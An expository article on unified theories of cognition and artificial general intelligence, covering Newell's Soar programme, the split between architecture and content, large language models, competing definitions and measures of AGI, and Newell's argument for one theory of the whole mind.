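# Unified Theories of Cognition and Artificial General Intelligence as Comprehensive Theories

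## What is a theory of a whole mind?

A theory of a whole mind is meant to explain, with one set of ideas, everything a mind does, from seeing and remembering to reasoning, talking and learning. Most research on the mind is much narrower. A psychologist may spend a career on short-term memory, and an engineer may build a program that only plays chess.

Two research programmes have sought a theory of a whole mind. Allen Newell (1927–1992), an American scientist who helped to found artificial intelligence (AI), called for "unified theories of cognition", single sets of mechanisms that account for all of cognition, and proposed the computer program Soar as a candidate. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician turned AI researcher, helped to found artificial general intelligence (AGI), a field whose members want to build systems that can handle at least as wide a range of tasks as a human can. *A Qualitative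 Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (Rosenbloom, 2025) names both as attempts at a comprehensive theory, one whose fixed machinery includes every mechanism that general intelligence requires. Paul Rosenbloom, who created Soar with Newell and the computer scientist John Laird in the early 1980s, compares theories of this older kind with a recent rival, the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

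### From regularities to minds

Psychologists have collected a great many regularities, patterns in behaviour that nearly everybody shows. A famous one is Fitts's law, from 1954, which gives the time *T* that a person needs to move a pointer to a target:

*T* = *a* + *b* log₂(2*D*/*W*)

Here *D* is the distance to the target, *W* is its width, and *a* and *b* are constants that experimenters estimate from measurements. A target takes longer to reach if it is farther away or narrower. Because only the ratio of distance to width matters, a target twice as far away and twice as wide takes the same time to reach.

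*A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition* (Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1996) lists several more. The time people take to decide whether an item was on a list they memorised rises linearly with the length of the list. People learning an ordered list by repetition master its two ends before its middle. Nearly everyone stumbles over the sentence "Without her contributions failed to come in", which is grammatical but leads readers to take "her contributions" as a single phrase.

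A regularity can be useful without an explanation. Newell and two former students, Stuart Card and Thomas Moran, combined Fitts's law with models of typing to work out when a mouse, a light pen or a keyboard command would be fastest for a computer user. Fitts's law alone does not explain why hands and eyes behave that way. Explaining that requires a theory of the process that produces the regularity.

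Around 1980, Newell and Rosenbloom noticed that people speed up with practice along a curve of the same shape in a wide range of tasks. The curve is a power law, which means that each doubling of practice cuts the time by the same fraction. If going from 10 attempts to 20 cuts the time by a fifth, going from 100 to 200 also cuts it by a fifth. They explained this by chunking, in which a person who keeps meeting the same combination of elements stores it as one unit and then handles it in one step. Small combinations recur often and large ones rarely, so practice brings quick gains at first and slower ones later.

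So far this is a theory of one phenomenon. Newell called such a theory a "microtheory" when its makers did not have to fit it to theories of anything else. Lehman and colleagues compare this to a jigsaw puzzle in which each discipline has cut up its own part of the picture, sometimes overlapping with another discipline's part, with no guarantee that the pieces will fit together. Yet a single mind produces all the regularities. Someone who reads an instruction on a screen, remembers it and moves a pointer to the right button has shown three of them in a few seconds. A theory of the whole mind has to explain all three with the same memories and processes, working together at the speed at which people work. Chunking made some progress toward this. Rosenbloom's (2025) memoir *In Search of Insight* describes how it began as an explanation of practice curves and became a learning mechanism for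 a broad range of tasks. It later became part of Soar.

Some scientists accept a set of equations as a theory of a whole mind, while others accept a program or a verbal account. Lehman and colleagues want both a verbal account and a working program. Rosenbloom points out that a design on paper alone can be interpreted in several ways. A working program reduces this ambiguity because the programmer has to specify every step before it will run.

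### Architecture, variable content and system

Newell borrowed the idea of an architecture from computing. A computer can switch from playing a game to keeping accounts without being rewired, because only the program changes. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, proposed that human flexibility has a similar source. They defined the architecture of cognition as "the fixed system of mechanisms that underlies and produces cognitive behavior". It includes memory stores, learning processes and the procedure for making decisions. Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) goes further and describes a cognitive architecture as "a software implementation of a general theory of intelligence".

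What a mind knows is a different matter. Rosenbloom calls it variable content: the knowledge, skills and parameter values that the architecture works on and that can change. An architecture together with its variable content makes a system, and only a system can behave. Lehman and colleagues put this as a formula:

behavior = architecture × content

The multiplication sign is figurative but apt, because a product is zero when either factor is zero, and fixed machinery and knowledge likewise do nothing without each other.

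Their example is a word processor. It is content relative to the computer, which could run many other programs, but architecture relative to the document, because it gives the writer a fixed set of commands for composing a letter or a chapter. What counts as fixed therefore depends on the level of description. The example also shows that designers build assumptions into an architecture. Somebody writing a calculus textbook will want commands for equations, which a letter writer would not need. Similarly, anyone who designs a cognitive architecture makes a claim about what all thinking has in common.

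Rosenbloom gives an example from physics. Newton's law of gravitation, *F* = *G*(*m*₁ × *m*₂)/*r*², has a fixed structure (the equation) and variable content (the two masses and the distance between them). Without any values, we can still tell that heavier bodies and shorter distances mean a stronger pull, but not how strong it is. Similarly, a bare cognitive architecture yields a few general predictions, but a modeller has to add knowledge before it produces much behaviour to compare with a person's.

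This makes failures hard to interpret. A program that cannot play chess may lack some mechanism that chess requires, or it may never have learned the game. Rosenbloom's claim about comprehensive architectures concerns only the mechanisms.

Observers see only the behaviour of whole systems, so they must infer the architecture of the human mind. Newell and colleagues proposed doing this by studying where people fall short of ideal performance. If the architecture did its job perfectly, it would be invisible, because one could predict what people do from their goals, their knowledge and the task alone. But people fall short in characteristic ways, such as swapping two digits when dialling a telephone number they know. Memory errors, slips of the tongue, perceptual illusions and limits of speed reveal the architecture, and much of psychology amounts to cataloguing them. Newell and colleagues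 admitted that the method is laborious, because the programs running on an architecture hide its effects, and because rival architectures divide the mind so differently that comparing them is extremely difficult.

There is also the prior question of whether the mind has only one architecture. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that if the mind is built from separate modules, language might have one architecture and problem solving another. They still look for the smallest set of components common to as much of cognition as possible. They are betting that much of cognition shares components, and the idea of a unified theory depends on a similar bet.

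### Production rules

Content needs a form that fixed mechanisms can process. In Soar and a number of other cognitive architectures, much of it takes the form of production rules. A production rule pairs conditions with an action: if these conditions hold, do this. Lehman and colleagues build up a model of a baseball pitcher, and one of its rules, put into plain English, runs as follows:

*If you are pitching, and the batter is not yet out, and the batter is left-handed, then consider throwing a fast ball.*

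Another rule suggests a curve ball to any batter, and a third gives preference to the curve ball whenever both pitches are under consideration. Each rule applies whenever its conditions match the current situation, rather than in a set order like the steps of an ordinary program, so the modeller can add a rule about windy days without rewriting the others.

A production system is a program that consists of such rules and a process for matching them and carrying them out. The rules about left-handed batters are content, while the matching process is architecture and would work the same way on rules about algebra.

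### Large language models

Large language models have the same split, but in a different place. Such a model is a neural network, a very long calculation that combines its input with stored numbers called parameters, of which the largest models may have trillions. The form of the calculation is the architecture, and Rosenbloom notes that a fairly small number of general equations can express it. He calls theories based on these networks generative because the networks generate text or other data, and the fixed design is a generative architecture.

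Training sets the parameters. The program takes a stretch of text, hides what follows, and computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. It then compares these probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that word more probable. Developers repeat this over an enormous amount of text. The equations stay the same, so whatever the model learns about grammar, chemistry or baseball is stored in the parameter values, which are its variable content. To write, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

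Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. It changes the model's parameter values but not its basic design. Developers use it to specialise a general text predictor, or to steer its answers towards those that people rate highly. Rosenbloom's example is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues made in 2024 by fine-tuning a version of the language model Llama 3 on the results of 160 psychological experiments. They hoped to produce a general model of human behaviour, and whatever success they had came from changing the content of an existing system.

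Anyone can read the rule about left-handed batters and disagree with it, but a single parameter out of billions has no such plain meaning.

### Where the two programmes come from

Newell studied physics at Stanford, where he took every course he could from the mathematician George Pólya, who taught heuristics, or rules of thumb for solving problems. He then went to the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California, and studied how air-defence crews make decisions. In 1954 he heard a talk about a program that learned to recognise letters. According to Herbert Simon's (1997) biographical memoir *Allen Newell*, he decided there and then to study the mind by simulating it on computers, and always called this his "conversion experience".

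Newell built the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in elementary logic, with Simon and the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw. The program worked backwards from the theorem towards the axioms and used heuristics to choose among the many possible steps. Simon worked through it by hand in December 1955, and *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) dates its first proof on a machine to 9 August 1956. The National Academies Press tribute *Allen Newell* describes it as usually thought of as the birth of AI.

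But all its methods were specific to logic. The General Problem Solver, which the three men began in 1957, separated its problem-solving machinery from the description of any particular problem, an early version of the distinction between architecture and content. Its main method was to compare the present situation with the goal, pick an action that would reduce the most important difference, and treat any obstacle to that action as a new problem. Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate this with a trip from Pittsburgh to California. The main difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, so the program chooses a flight. The traveller has no ticket and is not at the airport, so the program must solve those problems first. The program tended to go deeper and deeper into subproblems, and its top levels had no way to regain control. Production rules, which Newell took up in the 1960s, offered a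 solution because a rule can respond to the situation at any moment.

In the mid-1970s Newell started a project to grow very large production systems by instructing them instead of programming them. He later described it as "a first-class failure". Laird and Rosenbloom both worked on it, and frustration with how disorganised large sets of rules became led to Soar in 1982. Rosenbloom was about to accept a post at Berkeley in 1983 when Newell, who had supervised his doctorate, asked him to stay and work on Soar with him and Laird. Newell presented Soar as a model for unified theories in lectures at Harvard in 1987 and in the book *Unified Theories of Cognition* in 1990. Rosenbloom later built another architecture, Sigma, so his judgments of cognitive architectures cover his own work as well as other people's.

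Goertzel's programme began as a protest against the direction AI had taken. Pei Wang's online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated in 2026), recounts that AI set out to build thinking machines but gradually turned, in the 1970s and 1980s, to special-purpose solutions for particular problems. A few researchers kept pursuing the original goal in near obscurity. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin (2007) gathered some of their work in the collection *Artificial general intelligence*, which gave it its current name. According to Wang, the name draws on the psychologists' notion of "general intelligence", the common factor behind people's scores on different mental tests. About forty people came to a first workshop in 2006. A conference series founded by Goertzel followed in 2008, and a journal in 2009. Goertzel's curriculum vitae (2021) lists a 1989 doctorate in mathematics,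 on optimisation methods, and the leadership of OpenCog, an open-source AI project whose successor is Hyperon.

The new field never settled on a definition. Wang and Goertzel define AGI roughly as research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, one that extends to fundamentally new areas. They have stressed that they mean a machine with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", not one that can already solve every kind of problem. In Newell's terms, this is a requirement on the architecture, since experience supplies the content. Many people now use "AGI" to mean a system that can do whatever humans can do. On that reading, it matters much less whether the ability comes from the fixed design or from training.

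## What does it mean for such a theory to be comprehensive?

Rosenbloom calls a theory of the mind comprehensive if it covers everything in some "natural maximal domain", the full range of phenomena that a theory of its kind would have to explain. Physicists have the same ambition for a "theory of everything", a single theory that would cover the whole physical universe. The domain is much harder to define for minds, and its definition determines which theories count as comprehensive.

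The definition rests on a loose idea of what a theory is. Rosenbloom (2026), in *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings*, takes the essence of a theory to be "aboutness", meaning that a theory is a body of material about some phenomena. Requirements people often place on a theory, such as accuracy or a law-like form, become qualities it can have to varying degrees. He adds comprehensiveness to these qualities himself rather than taking it from existing definitions of "theory".

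### Power, completeness and fidelity

Rosenbloom draws his criteria for judging theories as a graph that shows which criteria depend on which others. The main criterion is acceptance, or whether the relevant scientists adopt the theory. It depends directly on fidelity, lawfulness (whether the theory consists of coherent, general principles), usability and beauty, most of which depend on further criteria.

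In the graph, comprehensiveness is separate from acceptance and has a single arrow, which leads to power, the breadth of phenomena that a theory covers. Power comes in degrees, and a theory is comprehensive when the set of phenomena it covers, *C*, contains all of the maximal domain, *D*. We therefore cannot tell how much power a theory needs to be comprehensive without first settling *D*. The graph does not include *D* because it is not a quality that a theory can have more or less of.

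In this scheme, a theory doesn't have to be comprehensive to be accepted. Psychologists accept Fitts's law, although it covers only one kind of movement. Power contributes to acceptance indirectly, because Rosenbloom counts it as a kind of beauty when a small theory covers a great deal. But people who set out to build a theory of a whole mind do so because they want breadth.

A theory can be complete without being comprehensive. Suppose a theory of pointing movements gave the exact time and path of any movement by any person to any target. It would be complete, because it would have every part needed to answer the questions within its scope, but it wouldn't be comprehensive, because it would cover nothing about remembering a name or following an argument. Rosenbloom warns that a theorist can make any theory complete by dropping the questions it cannot answer, which he calls "a hollow approach".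 The word "natural" in his definition of comprehensiveness guards against a similar trick, since pointing movements are not a natural place for a theory of the mind to stop.

Many theories are powerful without being comprehensive. For example, a program that plays chess, Go and draughts is more powerful than one that plays only chess, but neither comes close to covering everything a mind does.

A theory's breadth does not guarantee its fidelity, or accuracy. For example, a theory that people take exactly one second over any mental task would cover everything from pointing at a button to proving a theorem, and it would be wrong about nearly all of these tasks. Rosenbloom still thinks that giving up some accuracy for a while is a reasonable research strategy for theorists of the whole mind. He compares this to planning a journey by sketching the whole route before working out each turn. It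 may be easier to make a broad, rough theory more accurate bit by bit than to broaden an accurate but narrow one. He sees Soar this way, whereas ACT-R, the psychologist John Anderson's cognitive architecture, puts accuracy first. He concedes that no theory of either kind has been very good at combining high accuracy with breadth in a single system.

Completeness and comprehensiveness are harder to distinguish when a theory is meant to explain the whole mind. Such a theory has to answer every question about minds, so any missing part makes it both less complete and less comprehensive. For example, an architecture that cannot learn while in use is incomplete and, for the same reason, not comprehensive.

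### Comprehensive architectures and comprehensive systems

Rosenbloom applies the idea to both architectures and systems. A comprehensive architecture contains all the mechanisms that general intelligence requires. A comprehensive system combines such an architecture with all the variable content it needs to behave intelligently across at least the domains of human performance.

A gap that lessons can close is in a system's content, not its architecture. For example, an adult who never had the chance to learn to read cannot, as a system, read a street sign, but her architecture lacks nothing needed for reading, since she could still learn.

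Architectures and systems also need different measures of power. Rosenbloom counts the capabilities an architecture can exhibit, such as reasoning, planning, learning and language, and the problems, or whole fields of problems, that a system can handle intelligently. In *On Minds*, Rosenbloom (2026) similarly asks that a cognitive architecture be integrative, accommodating every capability a mind needs, and general, applying across many or all problems. He rates cognitive architectures ahead of large language models on mechanisms but behind them on the range of problems.

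Whether an architecture is comprehensive depends on which mechanisms general intelligence requires, and how many it requires is in dispute. If engineers built a system that did everything people can do with far fewer mechanisms than cognitive architectures have, it would be more natural to conclude that general intelligence never required the missing mechanisms than that the system's architecture was not comprehensive. So deciding what is comprehensive has to start with what the mechanisms must achieve rather than with a list of mechanisms, and that means settling the maximal domain.

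### Everything a human mind does

Rosenbloom leaves the maximal domain largely open, and Newell's programme and AGI research aim at different ones.

Newell's domain was the human mind. According to *What is a unified theory of cognition?*, a set of student notes on his book, he used "cognition" broadly to include perception and the control of movement as well as thought. His examples ranged from memory and problem solving to dreaming.

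This domain is arguably natural, because it corresponds to something in the world. People dream with the same memories they use when awake, and a psychologist who finds a new regularity in human behaviour knows at once that it belongs on the list. But it is hard to say when the list is complete, because psychologists keep finding more regularities.

The human domain also includes things that have little to do with intelligence. People swap digits when they dial a telephone number, and a comprehensive theory of the human mind has to explain why. A machine that never swapped digits would be no less intelligent, and the same may be true of a machine that never dreamed. A theory of the human mind and a theory of general intelligence could therefore both be comprehensive and still cover different things.

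In *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, Rosenbloom (2023) tried to list what intelligence in general involves. He started with the ability to choose the best action for one's goals and to learn throughout life, then added ten items: being situated in an environment, awareness of oneself and others, imagining possible futures, generality across problems, feelings, purposes, language, collaboration, socialisation and education. He compiled the list by comparing earlier ones from researchers on cognitive architecture and AGI, and called any such list "inherently ad hoc to some degree". Feelings illustrate the difficulty of making such a list, because he defined them as sensations that "truly matter" to whoever has them but left unclear how that might apply to an artificial being.

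### Lists of human abilities

Psychologists who design intelligence tests have lists of their own, based on more than a century of data. The best established is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. It has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used this theory to define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They chose ten abilities and gave each a tenth of the total score:

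- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory, which holds information in mind for immediate use
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each ability comes with example tasks, many of them simple for a person. One is to say whether the made-up words "tref" and "gref" rhyme. A score of 100% would mean AGI. The group scored GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, at 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, at 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories.

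The list is useful as a maximal domain because anyone can check a system against it, but it may not be exhaustive. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a fuller version of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory with sixteen broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. Newell, by contrast, counted the control of movement as part of cognition. Even the shorter list includes some control of movement, since one speed test has the AI use a mouse to draw as many circles as it can in 20 seconds.

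Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their list is not exhaustive and that other weights would be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, usefully distinguishes the psychological theory from the choices made in applying it to AI. The theory is independent evidence because nobody developed it to judge AI. The adaptation of the tests, the weights and the pass mark are later choices, and the people who made them should present them as such.

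*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, starts from similar research and also lists ten faculties, but they are not the same ten. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. Knowledge of the world, which counted for a tenth of the score in the earlier list, is part of memory here. The framework does not count speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and it makes attention and metacognition separate entries.

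Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point. They propose giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting the share of people the system beats for each faculty. They hypothesize that a serious weakness in any one faculty will leave a system unable to do some things that most people can.

If that is right, a single average is a poor guide to comprehensiveness, because any gain in power raises it even if the system still has gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues make this point themselves with an imaginary system that scores 90% overall but zero for storing memories, and so would have a form of amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a measure that lowers the score for such gaps. The ordinary average of 90 and 10 is 50, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product,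 is only 30. His measure blends a range of averages, from the ordinary one to others that fall more sharply when some scores are low. GPT-5 scores 24% on it and GPT-4 scores 7%.

### Every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common, rather than choosing a list of what a theory must cover. They settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then made the range as wide as they could.

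In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which two coins are tossed and the agent guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads, winning a dollar when it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Almost any game, test or practical problem fits this pattern. They include every environment whose behaviour a computer program could specify, including those that involve chance, provided the total reward never exceeds 1.

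There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. They measure the complexity *K* of an environment by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, which they call the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), is then

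Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where *π* is the agent, *μ* is an environment, *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect there, and the sum runs over all the environments. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

They favour simplicity because intelligent people do. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and gives 58 next. We prefer the simpler rule without thinking, and the weights give higher scores to agents that do the same.

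With just two environments, a simple one with *K* = 2 and a more complex one with *K* = 5, the weights are 2^(−2) = 1/4 and 2^(−5) = 1/32. The specialist excels in the complex environment and is nearly useless in the simple one, while the generalist does well in the simple environment and poorly in the complex one.

| Agent | Reward in simple environment (weight 1/4) | Reward in complex environment (weight 1/32) | Weighted sum |
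|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.025 + 0.031 = 0.056 |
| Generalist | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.200 + 0.006 = 0.206 |

The generalist scores nearly four times as much as the specialist on the weighted sum, although the specialist would win on an ordinary average, by 0.55 to 0.50. A full calculation would include every other environment, but this is the pattern Legg and Hutter wanted. They rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess superbly and did nothing else, below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well and usually repeats the best one.

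No one can compute the full score, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and suggest testing agents on a large random sample of environments, an idea that *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) takes up.

A deeper problem is that *K* depends on the reference machine, the computer that runs the programs. An environment that takes five bits to describe on one machine might take two on another. Suppose that a different machine swaps the two values in the example, so that the specialist's favourite environment now has *K* = 2. The specialist's sum rises to 0.253 and the generalist's falls to 0.075, which reverses the ranking although neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter knew of this weakness and expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But eight years later, Leike and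 Hutter (2015) concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the measure is "entirely subjective".

The weights also make the domain narrower in practice than it looks. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) gives the example of environments with a complexity above 100. These make up almost all environments, since only finitely many can be described in 100 bits or fewer, yet together they have almost no effect on an agent's score.

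The set of all computable environments is a better maximal domain for theories of general intelligence than for theories of the human mind. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score especially well on their measure, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. Their domain includes strange worlds that no person could cope with, but dreams and misdialled numbers matter in it only if they affect an agent's rewards. Neither their domain nor Newell's contains the other.

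### Abilities and mechanisms

Rosenbloom's claim about comprehensive architectures is about mechanisms, which he defines as combinations of structures and processes, whereas the lists and the measure are about performance. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual do well in a range of information-processing tasks. We can therefore know that a system has an ability without knowing which mechanism produces its good results.

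A small game from Legg and Hutter shows that an agent can do well without the mechanism a task seems to require. The agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting earns a small reward each turn, while climbing earns nothing at first and then a larger reward on the way down. An agent that considers only its next reward will rest forever, while one that adds up its next two rewards will climb. An agent with the fixed rule "always climb" does just as well without looking ahead.

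The philosopher Ned Block took this kind of objection much further by imagining a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in an unfeasibly large table. Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care how an agent works as long as it succeeds across a huge range of environments. That position is consistent for a measure of intelligence, but a theory of the mind has to explain how the agent succeeds, and the table doesn't explain this.

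The ability lists differ in how much they consider the mechanisms behind performance. Burnell and colleagues state that their framework concerns what a system can accomplish, not how. They would test a system together with its built-in tools, although they concede that this is like crediting a person with more intelligence for owning a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues try to get closer to the mechanisms. They describe "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. For example, a language model with a long enough context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) can answer questions about last week's conversation without having stored any memory of it, because its input includes the whole conversation again. They therefore score memory storage separately from working memory. Even so, a task can only make such a shortcut harder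 to use, and cannot show which mechanism produced the answer.

A single mechanism can also support several abilities. Chunking, the learning process that Newell and Rosenbloom used to explain practice curves, makes people faster at a wide range of tasks. A list of ten abilities therefore does not imply any particular number of mechanisms.

The way psychologists developed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory widens the gap. They gave many tests to many people and used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together tests on which the same people tend to do well. The resulting abilities describe how people differ. A mechanism that worked equally well in everybody would not show up in such data, because it would not make anyone's score higher or lower than anyone else's. Newell instead looked for the architecture of the mind in regularities that nearly everyone shares.

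## Why did Newell want one theory in place of many?

Psychologists had found many regularities by the early 1970s, but Newell doubted that these would ever add up to a theory of the mind. He said so at a Carnegie-Mellon University symposium, where William Chase had asked him to comment on all the papers. In the published comments, *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), Newell praised the papers and counted the speakers among his favourite experimenters. But he had considered opening by estimating how many more papers of the same quality one of the speakers would write before retiring, then asking whether psychologists would understand the mind if they had all of those papers now.

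### Twenty questions with nature

In a few minutes Newell wrote down 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, each with at least one follow-up study that he knew of. They included the moon illusion (the moon looks larger near the horizon), how chess players perceive a position, and how people's pupils respond to things that interest them. He also listed 24 either/or questions behind much of the experimental work. Do people have one memory, or separate short-term and long-term memories? Does the mind process things one at a time or all at once? Do we forget because memories fade, or because other memories interfere with them?

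The title of Newell's paper "You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win" refers to a parlour game in which one player identifies an object that another has in mind by asking up to twenty yes-or-no questions. If each answer halves the possibilities, twenty answers can pick out one object from about a million. Newell thought psychologists were playing this game with nature by framing a question with two possible answers, running an experiment to settle it and going on to the next. The questions never seemed to get settled, even though every experiment yielded some information.

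In his example, people hear three items in the left ear while three others arrive in the right. They find it easier to report everything from one ear and then everything from the other than to report the items in simultaneous pairs. In the 1950s the psychologist Donald Broadbent explained this by the time it takes to switch between ears. Hundreds of papers later, while Newell was preparing his comments, the journal *Science* published yet another explanation, that items fade the longer they stay in short-term memory. Newell did not judge whether it was right, but he was confident that it would not settle the matter.

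Newell estimated that if psychologists carried on like this for thirty years, they would have about a hundred more phenomena and forty more either/or questions. He hoped the number of phenomena would double in ten years, but he couldn't see how anyone would put them together.

### Why the answers did not add up

One reason he gave is that people can do the same task in different ways. To predict what a person will do, a psychologist has to know the person's goal, the task and the fixed mechanisms of the mind. Together these narrow down the methods the person could be using. An experimenter who doesn't know the method cannot tell what a result means, and averaging over several methods can produce a false regularity.

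Suppose ten people each learn a pair of words in a single step, the first person on trial 1, the second on trial 2 and so on. The group's average score climbs steadily from 10% to 100%, although nobody learned gradually. An experimenter who saw only the average could get the wrong answer to another question on Newell's list, whether learning is continuous or all-or-none. In one of the symposium papers, David Klahr had nearly made a similar mistake. He timed people as they reported how many dots they saw when there were only a few. The time rose by 66 milliseconds for each extra dot, but by only 25 milliseconds when he looked at one person's answers and left out trials in which the eyes had moved.

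People have so many possible methods that a critic can always reopen a question by proposing a new one. Newell wanted theories that limited the options, and he thought most existing theories lacked a control structure, the part of a system that determines which operation comes next. He compared them to a list of a programming language's basic operations, such as adding or taking a logarithm, which does not show what sequences of operations a programmer can write. His main example was the influential model of memory that Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin published in 1968. The model described memory with quantitative precision but did not specify a fixed control structure, so theorists could invent a new procedure for every task.

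Newell's other reason was that psychologists carried only a short verbal summary of each result, such as "there are two memories", into the next study, so conflicts between findings could go unnoticed unless they were blatant. A researcher could also attack one piece of an explanation without showing that the alternative fitted everything else. Newell thought that anyone who challenged one result should have to account for a substantial part of the whole pattern. In AI, by contrast, he saw people repeatedly producing programs that did everything earlier programs had done and more.

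### Three remedies

His first remedy was to build complete models of how people do a task, including control. A diagram of boxes and arrows was not enough, because it cannot perform the task and leaves too much unspecified. Chase and Simon's theory of how chess players remember positions came closest because it had a working simulation, but it still lacked a psychologically realistic account of control. The only such account Newell knew of was the production system.

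The second was to choose one complex task and explain all of it. He suggested chess, which involves perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning, but thought almost any rich task would do. A partial example was Donald Dansereau's 1969 thesis on mental arithmetic, with problems such as 17 × 638. His simulation had at least half a dozen parameters, including the time it takes to move something into or out of memory. Dansereau measured these in small separate experiments rather than adjusting them until the simulation matched people's multiplication times, so those times could still be used to test it.

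The third remedy was to keep the many small experiments but build a single program to perform them all, taking its instructions for each one as a person would. The program might also take a standard intelligence test. According to Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), this idea occupied much of Newell's later career and led to Soar. All three remedies were meant to make theorists commit to claims detailed enough that a finding about one task would have consequences for others.

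### The argument of 1990

By the time Newell wrote *Unified Theories of Cognition*, psychologists had far more than 59 phenomena. Meyer and Kieras (1997), in *Précis to A Practical Unified Theory of Cognition and Action*, put the number of good quantitative regularities at around 3,000, and noted that another researcher had tabulated 29 for copy typing alone. Newell now argued that there was enough data to start on a theory of the whole. His case has four steps:

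1. One mind produces all of a person's behaviour. Even if it has separate parts, they have to work together, so a theory of one part is at risk from the start.
2. The data on any one task fit many different theories of that task. A microtheory is therefore underdetermined, meaning that the evidence cannot single it out from its rivals.
3. If the same mechanisms are at work in every task, a theory of those mechanisms has to fit all the data at once. Each further task rules out some of the candidates.
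4. Once theorists have estimated a parameter in one task, such as the time it takes to retrieve something from memory, they have to use the same value in the next. They cannot adjust it again to get a better fit.

A little algebra shows how the second and third steps work. Suppose a person takes 500 milliseconds to make a decision and press a key. The decision might take 300 milliseconds and the keypress 200, or the other way round, and we cannot determine which from this task alone. Now suppose that a second task requires the same decision followed by two keypresses, and takes 700 milliseconds. If the times are the same in both tasks, a keypress must take 200 milliseconds and the decision 300. Two theorists who modelled the tasks separately, each using their own values, could not have worked this out.

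The fourth step matters more as the number of tasks grows. Imagine ten tasks with eight measurements each. All ten depend on the same five processes, such as reading an item or pressing a key, and each task also depends on one process of its own. Each process has one parameter.

| | Ten separate models | One shared architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters for common processes | 10 × 5 = 50 | 5 |
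| Parameters for special processes | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Total free parameters | 60 | 15 |
| Measurements | 80 | 80 |
| Measurements per parameter | 1.3 | 5.3 |

For an eleventh task with eight measurements, the separate approach would need six more parameters, leaving only two measurements to test the model. The shared architecture would need one more parameter, leaving seven. Simon describes the same principle in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), that our confidence in a theory should grow with the ratio of data points explained to the theory's degrees of freedom, the things a theorist can adjust.

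Simon's article also has a real example of values carried over from one experiment to another. Short-term memory holds material for about 2,000 milliseconds unless people rehearse it. Other experiments show that it takes about 300 milliseconds to retrieve a familiar word or phrase from long-term memory and about 80 to pronounce each syllable. The longest list a person can hold should therefore satisfy

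2,000 = 300*C* + 80*S*

where *C* is the number of familiar units and *S* the total number of syllables. For one-syllable words this gives 2,000/380, or about 5.3 words. For three-syllable words it gives 2,000/540, or about 3.7. Nobody has to adjust anything to make these predictions, so an ordinary memory test can show that they are wrong.

But Simon got this far with a small model of one kind of memory, just as Dansereau had with mental arithmetic. The fourth step is a good argument for sharing parameters between theories, but theorists can share them without a theory of everything the mind does.

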